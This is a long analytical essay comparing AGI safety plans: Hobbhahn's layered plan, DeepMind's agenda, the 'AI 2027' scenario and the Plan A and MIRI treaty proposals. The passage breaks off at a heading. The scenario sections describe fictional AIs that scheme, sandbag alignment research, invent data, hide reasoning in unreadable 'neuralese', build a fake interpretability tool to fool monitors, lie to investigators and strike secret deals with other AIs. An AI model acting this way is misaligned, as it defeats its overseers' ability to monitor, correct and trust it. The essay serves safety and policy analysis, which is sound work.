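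From 2027 the agents do most of the work. Leaders can still decide what to assign them, and Jurkovic thinks it could matter a great deal whether safety gets 0.1% or 25% of the computing power. The quality of the research plan also matters, because even well-meaning agents may work on the wrong problems if the person who writes it is confused about AI safety.

He lists four things humanity needs in order to survive but did not have in December 2024. Companies had no sensible public plan for the handover and had not committed to giving safety a share of computing power. They could not keep states from stealing their models. Nobody had worked out how to survive the international tensions that AGI would cause, which were the main reason he put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at around 15%. And nobody had prepared for nationalisation.

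Jurkovic expected the American government to impose oversight "bordering on nationalization" in late 2026. He worried that the government would use a bad plan, written in a hurry by people without the right expertise, and that it might push out the researchers who understood safety. He therefore wanted people to draft better plans and build relationships with officials beforehand. If the government waited until after AGI, its intervention would add to the confusion. Aschenbrenner also expected the government to step in, but Jurkovic wrote more about how that could go wrong.

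He advises individuals to join the few organisations that will have influence, and to skip intermediate career steps where they can. Researchers outside the companies should multiply the importance of their work by the chance that a company will use it. One rough test is whether the company's staff would share it in their internal chat. Anyone who might need a security clearance should avoid debt, drugs and unnecessary foreign contacts.

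Jurkovic also says that the only work that matters is work that must happen before AGI, because "AGI can do the rest". This is a reasonable way to set priorities if people can trust the AGI, but it is not clear that they can. He expects outside researchers to become irrelevant as secrecy increases. If the best of them follow his career advice and join the companies before then, few people will be left to criticise the plans that Hobbhahn wants companies to publish.

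A reader asked whether one person could still make any difference if AGI was so close. Jurkovic replied that each new person added a relatively large share of the total effort because so few people were working on the problem. He said policy could use many more people.

### Objections to Hobbhahn's plan

Akash, the commenter who objected that Hobbhahn had left governments out, also detailed a government-focused plan. Its supporters would demonstrate dangerous AI abilities, help governments detect and respond to emergencies, and draft proposals for a national or international AI project. Those who briefed officials would practise answering counterarguments. Companies that had fallen behind would also need a plan. If OpenAI began to automate its research and its rivals could not catch up, the rivals might merge with it or work together to get governments to act.

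Akash thought the American government's reaction was very hard to predict. ChatGPT had made the government much more interested in AI, which many people had not foreseen, and the government had quickly passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see a detailed plan that relied mainly on governance. Jurkovic, writing at almost the same time and with a similar technical forecast, treated intervention by the American government as the default, which strengthens Akash's point.

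Another commenter liked the measures but thought Hobbhahn exaggerated how necessary each one was. Read literally, Hobbhahn's post implied that catastrophe was very likely even at a company that kept its model's reasoning readable and faithful and monitored it closely, if it had no containment as a backup. The commenter thought such a company would very probably meet the goal of having a first research AI that wasn't successfully scheming. Hobbhahn agreed, and said he should have written that leaving out a measure would clearly create more risk than he, or humanity, ought to accept, and that the acceptable level was far below certain catastrophe.

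This makes his claims more believable but gives the company less guidance. The company would have to do everything in Layer 1 if every item were essential, but if each item only lowers the risk, a company with three months to spare needs to know which ones lower it most. Hobbhahn gives no estimates. He recognises this gap and suggests that someone set a safety budget and a level of risk, then work out what the budget would allow.

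Other commenters asked what would happen outside the company. Nine weeks after OpenAI released o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model about as capable, probably without stealing any weights. One commenter asked how the company would use so short a lead to stop others from building something dangerous. Another noted that the strongest states could still steal weights protected at SL4 if they made it a top priority. Hobbhahn had said that his post was about reaching a trustworthy first AI, so these comments partly fault him for answering a narrower question. But three months of caution by one company may achieve little if a less careful rival is nine weeks behind.

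One commenter proposed a different strategy for the same two or three years, in which companies would not build vastly superhuman AI at all. They would align and contain weaker systems as well as they could, use them to speed up technical work on governance, and press governments and other companies to enforce the limit. Companies would not have to trust each generation of AI to align the next, but the strategy depends on the government action that Hobbhahn assumed would not come.

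Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who had spent a couple of decades in cognitive neuroscience, made a different criticism of the plan in 2025. He thought Hobbhahn's post and the replies to it contained fairly complete plans for control and interpretability, but that these only support alignment or make up for its failures. He argued that nobody had explained how to produce an aligned AGI. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post had similarly argued that containment works only until it fails, and that reading a model's reasoning helps only if the company stops using the models it catches scheming, which it might not do in a race.

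The commenter suggested training models to follow instructions strictly, rather than to hold ethical values of their own, so that developers could still correct them. But companies sell these models and will want them to refuse harmful requests from customers. The commenter did not know how to balance strict instruction-following with these refusals.

Herd doubts that we can infer much from the good behaviour of existing models. He thinks they act mostly from habit, whereas more capable systems will reason about their goals and may end up with different ones. This is speculative, as he would probably admit, since he says nobody has a good theory of how training instils goals. But it is a serious challenge to a plan that places better alignment methods in Layer 2.

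### What companies have published since

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind give a reason to take Herd's objection seriously. They expect each generation of aligned AI to help align the next, which they call bootstrapping. Unlike an aligned model, a misaligned one might not try its best at this work, even if safeguards kept it from causing severe harm, and it could sabotage research that people would find hard to check.

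Hobbhahn's second goal is therefore too weak for his own purposes. A company could meet it by containing a scheming model and avoid an immediate disaster, but still not get the century of honest alignment research that is supposed to follow.

DeepMind published the paper in April 2025, three months after Hobbhahn asked companies for detailed plans. The work was already under way in late 2024, so the paper wasn't a reply to him, but one of its aims was close to his. Samuel Albanie, a co-author, said in Filan's interview *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* that the authors wanted to explain their choices and expose them to criticism from inside and outside the company. Google (2025) called the paper a "starting point" for conversations with the rest of the industry.

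Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. Because it might come sooner than expected, they prefer "anytime" measures, which a company could quickly add to its existing methods. They concentrate on misuse by people and on misalignment. To defend against misalignment, the company tries to train an aligned model and, in case that fails, also limits what the model can do and monitors it, as it would an employee it didn't trust.

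Like OpenAI before it, DeepMind would use AI to help people judge a more capable model. For example, two copies of a model might look for flaws in each other's answers and explain them to a person. One reader objected that this assumes the copies already aim to find the truth. A reply said that the researchers try to design the contest so that honesty is the winning strategy. Their mathematical results support this under certain assumptions, though a trained model may not behave as the theory predicts.

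The second defence is close to Hobbhahn's Layer 1. A cheap monitor checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more capable, more expensive one. Shah and colleagues warn that training a model on the monitor's verdicts could make the model's bad behaviour harder to detect.

Shah and colleagues also assume that AI will improve fairly smoothly as computing power and research effort increase, so that developers can test their methods at each step and find mistakes before the next. But once AI does the research, effort could grow so fast that many steps fit into a few months, leaving people little time to notice and fix problems. Shah and colleagues would also use AI to speed up safety research, but this is not their main aim, as it had been for OpenAI.

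The paper covers the techniques in far more detail than Hobbhahn's post, but it is an incomplete answer to his request. Shah and colleagues call it a roadmap rather than a solution. They leave superintelligence for later and leave out governance, which they consider at least as important as the technical work. Because the paper is a research agenda, it doesn't commit DeepMind's leaders to a delay of three months or any other length.

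In June 2026 DeepMind published a 35-page plan for containing AI agents if alignment fails, as reported in Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026). This adds detail to the defence that DeepMind's own researchers say would not be enough for bootstrapping. OpenAI has also published a document with "our plan" in its title, by Altman and Jakub Pachocki, which appears in a reading list in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

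Hobbhahn was right that companies should explain their plans, but more detailed plans may not be what they need most. One reader of DeepMind's 2025 paper liked the approach and thought the safety team was doing good work. The reader thought a bigger obstacle was that the company's leaders might not be willing to make even moderate sacrifices for safety, and thought the same was true of Anthropic.

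## A forecast with two endings: "AI 2027"

In the introduction to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors call the scenario "not a recommendation or exhortation". They aimed to predict accurately, and Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a footnote that they hope the events they describe never happen. Planners can still learn from the better of the two endings, in which a company's leaders give up some speed for safety, because it shows how much else has to go right for this to work.

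The authors wrote the story in chronological order, asking at each stage what would happen next. They then scrapped that draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They finished the race ending first. The slowdown ending was harder to write because they had to reach a good outcome from a bad starting point.

### From January to September 2027

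The scenario measures the intelligence explosion with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 3 means that the fictional company OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI help as it would in three weeks without it.

| Date | Model | Ability | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Solves well-specified coding problems quickly but struggles with long tasks | 1.5 |
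| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost matches the top human experts at designing and running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better than the best human engineers, and faster and more cheaply | 4, rising to 10 by June |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Each copy does AI research better than any human | 50 |

These multipliers cover algorithms only. "AI 2027" attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power. Because computing power keeps growing at its normal rate, a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress by a factor of only about five.

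In February, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights. OpenBrain has just shown the model to the US government, and a cabinet member has suggested nationalising the company. The President only adds security requirements to its defence contract, but these come too late. Using an insider's credentials, the thieves copy about 4% of the model from each of some 25 servers and finish in under two hours. An AI monitor notices the unusual traffic, but nobody stops the transfer. The President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, China's leading AI company, but they do little damage because China has already cut its main data centre off from outside networks.

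In March, OpenBrain gives up readable reasoning. A model that reasons in words passes information from one step to the next through a single token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries about 16.6 bits of information (log₂ 100,000). Agent-3 instead passes itself long lists of numbers that could carry more than 1,000 times as much. "AI 2027" calls this "neuralese", and people can't read it. To find out what Agent-3 is thinking, researchers have to ask it for a summary or rely on their limited tools for examining its internal activity.

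"AI 2027" suggests that leading companies had not yet adopted neuralese because it made training less efficient, and predicts that the trade-off will look much better by April 2027. It also says that the first AIs to automate research might still reason in mostly faithful English, which would make misalignment much easier to notice and the whole story more optimistic.

OpenBrain's plan for aligning Agent-3 is the one that OpenAI's Superalignment team announced in 2023. The company will align a model good enough to speed up alignment research, check that the alignment worked, and use the model to align the next one. The first step partly succeeds. Agent-3 isn't scheming, but it tries to produce work that looks good to OpenBrain, whether or not it is good. Early in training it sometimes invents data. It does so less often as training goes on, which could mean that it has become more honest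 or better at lying.

The second step is therefore inconclusive. The safety team tempts Agent-3 to misbehave, for example by telling it that the employee who monitors it is on sick leave, but by now the model can identify some of these situations as likely tests. The team also deliberately trains some misaligned models and finds that its methods can't correct the worst of them, but OpenBrain goes on to the third step anyway.

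The resulting AI, Agent-4, schemes against the company. It does poor work on the few alignment projects that might expose it and plans to align its successor, Agent-5, to itself. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are running at about 50 times human speed. Agent-3 is supposed to supervise them but can no longer follow their reasoning.

When OpenBrain's researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to. The probes are prone to false alarms, though, so the evidence is circumstantial. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, but OpenBrain is only two months ahead of its rival DeepCent.

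In October, a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. After the outcry, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, and the committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

### The two endings

| | Race | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| **The committee's decision** | Keep using Agent-4, with some fixes | Slow down and reassess, by six votes to four |
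| **Agent-4** | Stays in use and builds Agent-5 to make the world safe for itself | Loses its shared memory, then is shut down |
| **The next models** | Reason in ways people can't follow | Reason in English at first |
| **Superintelligence** | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| **Deal with China** | Two misaligned AIs arrange it in 2029 | An American AI and a misaligned Chinese one arrange it in July 2028 |
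| **2030** | The AIs kill almost everyone | People are alive and rich, under a world government that the US controls |

The slowdown delays superintelligence by about four months, close to the three months Hobbhahn thought a company might accept. The better ending therefore requires only slightly more patience from a company than he assumed, but the company has to use those months extremely well.

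In the race ending, the committee accepts fixes that remove the warning signs but leave Agent-4's aims unchanged. Agent-5 is cheaper to run than the models before it, so few people want to pay for an older and less capable monitor. Agent-2 does most of the monitoring, but it is far less capable than Agent-5. Agent-5 builds a fake interpretability tool that gives accurate results in every test but wrongly reports that the model's thoughts are harmless, and people who suspect a trick sound like conspiracy theorists.

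### How the slowdown works

Before the committee switches Agent-4 off, OpenBrain locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, forcing them to write to one another in English. Weaker models read the messages and collect examples of lies, which the safety team uses to train a lie detector. The company also brings in several dozen outside researchers, quintupling its expertise in alignment.

The researchers then question frozen copies of Agent-4 from one and two weeks earlier, keeping them apart and asking each about its past research. The copies all claim that their methods for reading a model's internals are too complicated for people to understand, but they contradict one another on the details. In fact, Agent-4 has mostly solved the problem and is keeping the solution for its own use. This persuades OpenBrain's leaders to shut it down.

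The replacement, Safer-1, starts from Agent-2's original training and leaves out neuralese. Other AIs reword its written reasoning so that it can't easily hide messages in the phrasing, and separate copies make a plan, explain it and carry it out. Nobody trains the model to make its reasoning look good, since that could teach it to hide bad intentions. With these restrictions, Safer-1 reaches a multiplier of 20, compared with the 70 that Agent-4 had reached by then.

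Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training rewards much the same behaviour as before. But people can read its plans, so it can't get far with them. The team tries many training methods and reads the model's reasoning each time to see which goals it has learned. By January 2028 the team has produced Safer-2, an aligned model whose reasoning people can read. Safer-2 helps check Safer-3, whose reasoning people can no longer read directly, and Safer-3 designs the superintelligent Safer-4.

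According to a footnote by Kokotajlo and Lifland, OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1 because unaided humans can no longer keep up with the research. The company believes it can control Agent-4 during this work. This is a large risk to leave in a footnote, because the first step away from a scheming AI depends on that AI's help with the same kind of task it had been sabotaging.

OpenBrain also loses its lead because of the slowdown. In November, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to effectively shut down the AI projects of the five largest American rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, about five times DeepCent's. The rivals' leaders agree not to sue and to accept token payments in return for positions in the merged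 project. The merger is much like the one Aschenbrenner wanted, but it happens in a few weeks during a crisis.

China now fears that it will fall permanently behind and asks for a mutual slowdown. Diplomats consider a pause, a joint project and an international regulator. Inspectors could check that chips were switched off, or tamper-resistant devices could report what the chips were doing. "AI 2027" argues that such devices could work even if each side hid some data centres, because a hidden site with 5% of the earlier computing power could do research only about 5% as fast. But the two governments reach no agreement, because neither wants to be seen giving in and neither trusts the devices enough.

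In February 2028, Safer-3 gives the President three choices: hold back and lose to China, race to win, or make a deal. Safer-3 isn't certain that people will keep control of its successors, and it thinks a more cautious pace would reduce the risk. The President decides to race, so even in the slowdown ending, the slowdown is over within about four months.

The deal comes in July, when people no longer understand the AIs negotiating it. China's AI, DeepCent-2, secretly tells Safer-4 that it doesn't care about China and would betray it for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs agree on a public treaty and a secret bargain. To enforce both, they design another AI, Consensus-1, and chips that can run only that AI. The two countries then begin replacing their old chips. The White House knows about the secret bargain, but the Chinese government doesn't, and around 2030 China's own AIs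 help overthrow that government.

Consensus-1 also appears in the race ending, where it serves two AIs that care nothing for people. Officials in both endings see much the same popular treaty, which a superintelligence recommends and new chips will enforce. People survive in the slowdown ending because Safer-4 really is aligned, though nobody in the story can verify this. The case for its safety "seems to check out", but AIs wrote most of it, and some of the alignment team beg for more time and don't get it.

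### The safeguards that arrive late or never

The slowdown ending uses much of Hobbhahn's first layer: readable reasoning, monitoring by weaker models, and containment of a model that may be scheming. It also has strong security, at SL4 to SL5 by December 2027. OpenBrain gave up readable reasoning in March. Restoring it is the most useful thing the company does in October, but by then OpenBrain loses most of its research speed and its whole lead by doing so.

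OpenBrain devotes few resources to containment before October. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it spends 1% of its computing power on monitoring. If the monitor takes a tenth as much computing power to run as Agent-4, it can check only a tenth of what Agent-4 computes. Of the 200 OpenBrain researchers with access to the best models at the start of 2027, 140 work on making them more capable and 10 work on alignment.

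Other safeguards are absent or limited. Hobbhahn wanted leaders to agree beforehand on what evidence would make them pause. OpenBrain has 15 people from the kind of team that writes such policies, yet no rule in the story requires anyone to stop using Agent-4. The safety team has to argue for stopping from scratch, while a rival is two months behind. Outside evaluators get one week with a smaller version of Agent-3 before its public release, and the story shows none of them testing Agent-4. Britain's AI Security Institute had an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain interprets "deployment" as public release and keeps its internal models to itself.

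Nothing protects the whistleblower either. In May, when the government requires security clearances, OpenBrain sidelines or fires some people sympathetic to AI safety for fear that they will talk to the press. The October vote happens only because somebody talks anyway. Congress sends subpoenas but passes no law restraining the company, and no treaty negotiated by people takes effect.

### Luck, and a small committee

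OpenBrain is lucky to catch Agent-4. Agent-4 had expected the noise experiment and had deliberately done badly on some other tasks so that its poor alignment work wouldn't stand out, but it guessed wrong about which tasks the researchers would use for comparison. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it "very plausible" that nobody would have caught Agent-4. The committee's later vote would have tied if one member had voted differently.

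The luckiest turn is that, within about three months of the vote, the team finds a training method that gives a model the right goals. Readable reasoning helps by showing the team when a method has failed, but it can't guarantee that a better method exists or that anyone will find it so quickly. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned but can't risk slowing down. It picks a low-effort method that looks to everyone present as if it will work, and the method fails.

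In the slowdown ending, the aligned superintelligence obeys the Oversight Committee. After the merger, the committee consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. All of them must approve any change to the AIs' written rules. Every member can also read the others' conversations with the AIs, so that nobody can use a superintelligence to plot in secret.

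These rules protect the members from one another much better than they protect everyone else. The committee releases a version of Safer-4 to the public with secret instructions to improve opinion of AI. The Vice President, who trailed badly in March 2028, wins the presidential election in November. The committee gives both parties equal access to Safer-4's advice, partly on principle and partly because members fear that someone would expose them if they didn't. "AI 2027" calls the election mostly fair, which seems generous given that one candidate's administration had been taking credit for AI and a superhuman system had been told to make AI popular.

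"AI 2027" leaves open whether the committee ever gives up its power and treats both outcomes as plausible. Members who favour democracy might alert Congress, and control might spread from there to the public. Or the committee might keep its power permanently, perhaps while appearing to respect elections. Katzke and Futerman's warning about the few people who control a superintelligence therefore applies to the good ending as well.

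### Would Agent-4 allow it?

One objection to the slowdown ending is that Agent-4 should have been able to stop ten people from voting to cut off its memory. It is smarter than the people investigating it, handles the company's cybersecurity, and has great influence over daily operations.

One of the scenario's authors called this a good objection and said he had considered it before publication. He kept the story as it was partly because Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but much weaker at office politics. The committee might also have made its decision where Agent-4 couldn't observe it, and locked the memory before Agent-4 found out. He also said the race ending already showed roughly what would happen if Agent-4 could talk its way out of trouble.

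The first reason is plausible, since OpenBrain trained Agent-4 mainly to do research. The second is harder to believe, since Agent-4 guards OpenBrain's network. The third is mostly a concession, because if a model in Agent-4's position would usually win the argument, the race ending is the normal result, not the slowdown.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), a later scenario from the same organisation, departs from the original on this point, and one commenter listed Agent-4's resistance among its main assumptions. The later scenario also gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each a month behind, because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. That makes it even harder for one company to slow down, since OpenBrain would lose its lead to an American competitor before it lost it to China.

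A more basic objection is that AI research may never speed up fifty-fold, because extra researchers don't bring extra computing power for experiments, a limit Aschenbrenner accepts. "AI 2027" allows for some of this by making OpenBrain's progress on algorithms only four times faster when the company runs the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed, but it describes that figure as an uncertain best guess. Its forecasts up to 2026 mostly extend existing trends, while those for 2027 depend on estimates of how much AI will speed up its own development. It says progress that year could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster.

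If AI progress were a fifth as fast as "AI 2027" assumes, the nine months from the first superhuman coder to superintelligence would become almost four years. A four-month pause would still let a rival two months behind catch up, but a few months' lead would help the rival much less. Governments would also have years to negotiate an agreement and build ways to verify it. The starkness of OpenBrain's choice in October 2027, between trusting Agent-4 and losing to China, therefore depends on the assumed speed.

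### How far the authors endorse it

The slowdown ending closes with a second reminder that it is a forecast. The authors say it makes optimistic assumptions about technical alignment, and they call it their best guess at how people might muddle through with a combination of luck, some rude awakenings, a lot of alignment work, and "virtuous people winning power struggles".

They wrote it partly to prompt people more optimistic than themselves to set out their views. They say many of these people, most notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending, and they would like the companies to sketch a ten-page scenario of their own. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland add that, based on private conversations, they believe most people at the leading companies don't expect to slow down at all, and instead have in mind something more like the race ending, except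 that the AIs turn out to be aligned from the start.

The team made its own recommendation later, in July 2026, when it called for a verified slowdown between the United States and China that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

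## A verified agreement first: "Plan A" and the proposed treaties

The slowdown in "AI 2027" lasts about four months and ends well largely through luck. In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, proposed a ten-year slowdown in *AI 2040: Plan A*. This is also a story with specific dates, but this time the group recommends the course of action it describes, calling it the least bad plan it knows. In the story, the United States and China agree to hold AI development back, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

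In Rodriguez and Cox's interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo explained why he wants so much more time. A capable misaligned model may hide its aims until it no longer needs to, so developers can't count on finding and fixing each fault as they go. He expects they would have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes start again with a different design. He thinks the work will probably take more than a year, and he doubts that even a decade would be enough if people did all of it unaided.

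This challenges the idea of a plan for one company, such as Hobbhahn's, because a rival would overtake any company that waited for years. Only governments can slow all the companies at once, and neither the American nor the Chinese government will do so for long unless it can check on the other.

Short timelines make the agreement more urgent because they leave less time to negotiate it and because a late agreement would be less useful. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a team member wrote that secret projects become much more worrying if the deal begins when an intelligence explosion is well under way. In the story, the deal begins about a year before AI can fully take over coding. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028.

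In Plan A, people negotiate the deal themselves, instead of leaving it to AIs as they do in "AI 2027". Plan A also lets many companies and countries catch up with the leaders, so that no small committee ends up controlling a superintelligence, as one does in "AI 2027".

### How the deal would work

*Introducing Plan A*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, describes how the plan works. Its writer contributed to the plan but speaks only for himself. The story assumes a wise US president, while every other country pursues its own interests, including by cheating.

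The deal focuses on chips, which are much harder to copy or hide than software. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. The two governments would order these companies to supply only licensed customers and send inspectors to make sure they did.

The governments would then look for the chips already sold. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, which use a power station's worth of electricity and are hard to conceal. Inspectors would use sales records to find most of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that the search could account for 98.5% of existing chips. The chips they found would go to licensed data centres that the other country's auditors could enter.

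Monitoring equipment in the data centres would show each country what the other's chips were doing. According to Astral Codex Ten, it would take one to two years to get ready. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first devices would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. In the story, companies stop making their models more capable while safeguards are put in place, and start again in January 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* adds that the pause could last longer if the two countries weren't yet confident they could prevent the theft of model weights.

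Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek then keep training and selling models, but under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. Each country regulates its own companies. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team insists that the deal creates no central global regulator.

In the mid-2030s the two countries stop raising the capability ceiling, at about the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs spend the next few years on alignment research, in data centres designed to contain them even if they want to escape. Other AIs monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. Much of this is also in the first layer of Hobbhahn's plan, but here companies no longer have to race, so they have little reason to give up readable reasoning as OpenBrain did. They build superintelligence only after they have solved alignment, and the pause continues if that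 takes longer than expected.

The deal would also require companies to publish how they train their models and what research they do, though customers' conversations would stay private and companies would keep their model weights. Outsiders could then spot unsafe practices or find out if a company was secretly training its AIs to be loyal to someone.

The deal must also be reversible. Kokotajlo points out that if the deal broke down, the world might by then have ten or a hundred times as much computing power as when it began, so a new race would go much faster than the old one. The two countries would therefore put new data centres in places such as Mongolia, where either could destroy them if the deal collapsed. The team calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

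### Why the missing chips set a deadline

Even if inspectors can trace 98.5% of chips, a government could secretly use the other 1.5% to build a superintelligence. The deal is safe only until such a project might succeed, which the team estimates would take somewhat more than a decade, according to Astral Codex Ten.

A figure like that could come from a rough calculation. In the discussion of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan said that a secret project would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading companies had before the deal. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times less computing power makes an intelligence explosion about six times slower. If the same relationship holds at 30 times less, the secret project would be about 14 times slower (6^(log₁₀ 30)). Progress that would have taken the leading companies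 one more year would take the secret project until about 2044.

The estimate is very uncertain, though. The team's 80% range for the effect of ten times less computing power is 3.5 to 8 times slower. By the same calculation, the secret project would need 6 to 22 years, and at the low end would finish in 2036, well before the legal projects. The new figures are also less reassuring than those in "AI 2027", which assumed that a hidden site would slow down in proportion to its loss of computing power. Under the new estimate, a site with 5% of its earlier computing power would still work about 10% as fast.

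The secret project would also have to avoid detection for all those years. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes the team's estimate that the project has less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and moving fast enough to win. The team expects that by 2040, lie detectors and better auditing tools will have all but ruled out a hidden project. But nobody has those lie detectors yet, so the deal would rely partly on inventions made while it was in force.

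Publishing research makes the problem worse, because a secret project could copy every discovery. The team therefore wants progress to come mainly from more computing power, which the secret project lacks, and wants to slow the development of better algorithms. It expects companies to invest less in algorithms if they have to give them away. However, a podcast host who had interviewed Romeo Dean, one of the plan's authors, said in the discussion of *AI 2040* that Dean had conceded that most of this slowdown would have to come from regulation.

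### The agreement that MIRI drafted

Some people want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, at least for a long time. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that governments prohibit superintelligence for 20 years while they build institutions that could manage it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about superintelligence, published a proposal with more legal detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries could join.

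MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, begins from the premise that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely be catastrophic, no matter who built it. The draft treaty would therefore ban attempts to build it and limit training to well below what existing models used. Companies would have to report any training run above 10²² FLOP (arithmetic operations) and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The treaty would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, with a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model. GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

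Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a monitored facility. A cluster that size cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 and is about what a well-funded university laboratory might have, so the rule would exempt most household computers but cover far more than the AI companies. A new technical body would track chips from the factory onwards and make sure monitored facilities did no forbidden training. It would have to shut down any facility whose chips it couldn't verify.

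The draft also restricts research, since better algorithms would eventually make the limits on training useless. Scientists could still develop AI for medical diagnosis or industrial automation, but they could not freely work on more efficient AI chips, training spread across many locations, or methods that bring general-purpose AI much closer to superintelligence. As a precedent, MIRI cites the American doctrine that some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it.

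A country accused of breaking the agreement would have five days to respond. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. Because the council decides unanimously, either member could presumably block a finding against itself. But the draft also lets countries with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence freeze assets, restrict trade and, as a last resort, carry out limited cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. They would have to give their reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and stop once the forbidden work stopped.

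A country could leave with 12 months' notice, during which the others could make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. This closes a loophole, but a country determined to build superintelligence might leave without notice, and the others would again have to rely on sanctions and attacks.

MIRI expects governments to work up to this agreement in stages. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips within their borders. They would then open secure lines between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. Next they would negotiate limits and jointly test ways to verify them. The binding agreement would come last, and other countries would join it.

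| | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Reach an aligned superintelligence at a safer pace | Prevent superintelligence until developing AI no longer carries these risks |
| **Development in the meantime** | Continues under a rising ceiling | Stops, apart from small or specially approved training runs |
| **Length of the pause** | About five years at the level of top human experts, or longer if alignment isn't solved | No fixed end, with a review every three years |
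| **Research** | Companies must publish it | Governments monitor or ban the dangerous kinds |
| **Force** | Either side can destroy the new data centres if the deal collapses | Limited attacks on anyone building superintelligence, as a last resort |

The two proposals differ mainly because they assume different things about AI at the level of top human experts. Kokotajlo's team needs such AIs to do most of the alignment research and thinks developers can contain them for long enough. One reader found it hard to believe that people could live with millions of them for years and stay in charge. The answer in the discussion of *AI 2040* was that if containment stops working at a lower level of capability, the two countries should pause there instead. However, the countries would have to discover the failure in time, and Kokotajlo himself says AIs may hide what they want.

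Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A, and compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. MIRI's proposed halt would avoid much of that risk, but it would have to last much longer because people would be solving alignment mostly without AI help. The AI Futures Project calls an indefinite halt Plan S, and one of its team members told a reader that it might be better than Plan A.

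### Would the two governments agree?

China might agree because it is behind the United States. It has far less computing power, so a deal that guarantees a tie is better than what it can expect from a race. It also has its own reasons to worry about losing control of AI.

This treats China as if it were one person. A reader of *AI 2040* objected that the deal might make ordinary Chinese people much richer while reducing the power of Xi Jinping and the people around him, who would have to sign it. Another reader answered that these leaders would be in more danger if the United States won the race to superintelligence, since they might lose power altogether or even be killed. But the same reader admitted that neither government seems to see AI as more than an important economic and military technology. If so, China's leaders have no reason to fear losing that race.

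In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a defender of the plan conceded much of this, saying that China would have much less reason to want a deal if it caught up or didn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The defender added that the United States would then have more reason to want one. That is fair, but a deal requires both countries to want it at the same time.

China might also sign the agreement and then cheat. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that China would benefit from slowing the United States down even if its own secret project never succeeded. The team thinks a project with so little chance of victory isn't worth the risk. That argument is convincing only if China would face serious consequences for getting caught, which depends on how the United States would respond.

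The United States may be harder to persuade than China. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a president can't simply order all this, because private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money and courts protect property. A reader of the announcement thought that a government alarmed enough to make the deal would take over the AI companies first, since voters dislike them and the legal powers already exist. If so, Aschenbrenner's Project might come before any deal with China.

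Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at only 5–20%. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that slowing the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies rely heavily on American progress. He also supports smaller steps that would be useful even without the larger deal, such as tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and making companies use perhaps 80% of their computing power to serve customers.

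### Could someone get around the limits, or outlast them?

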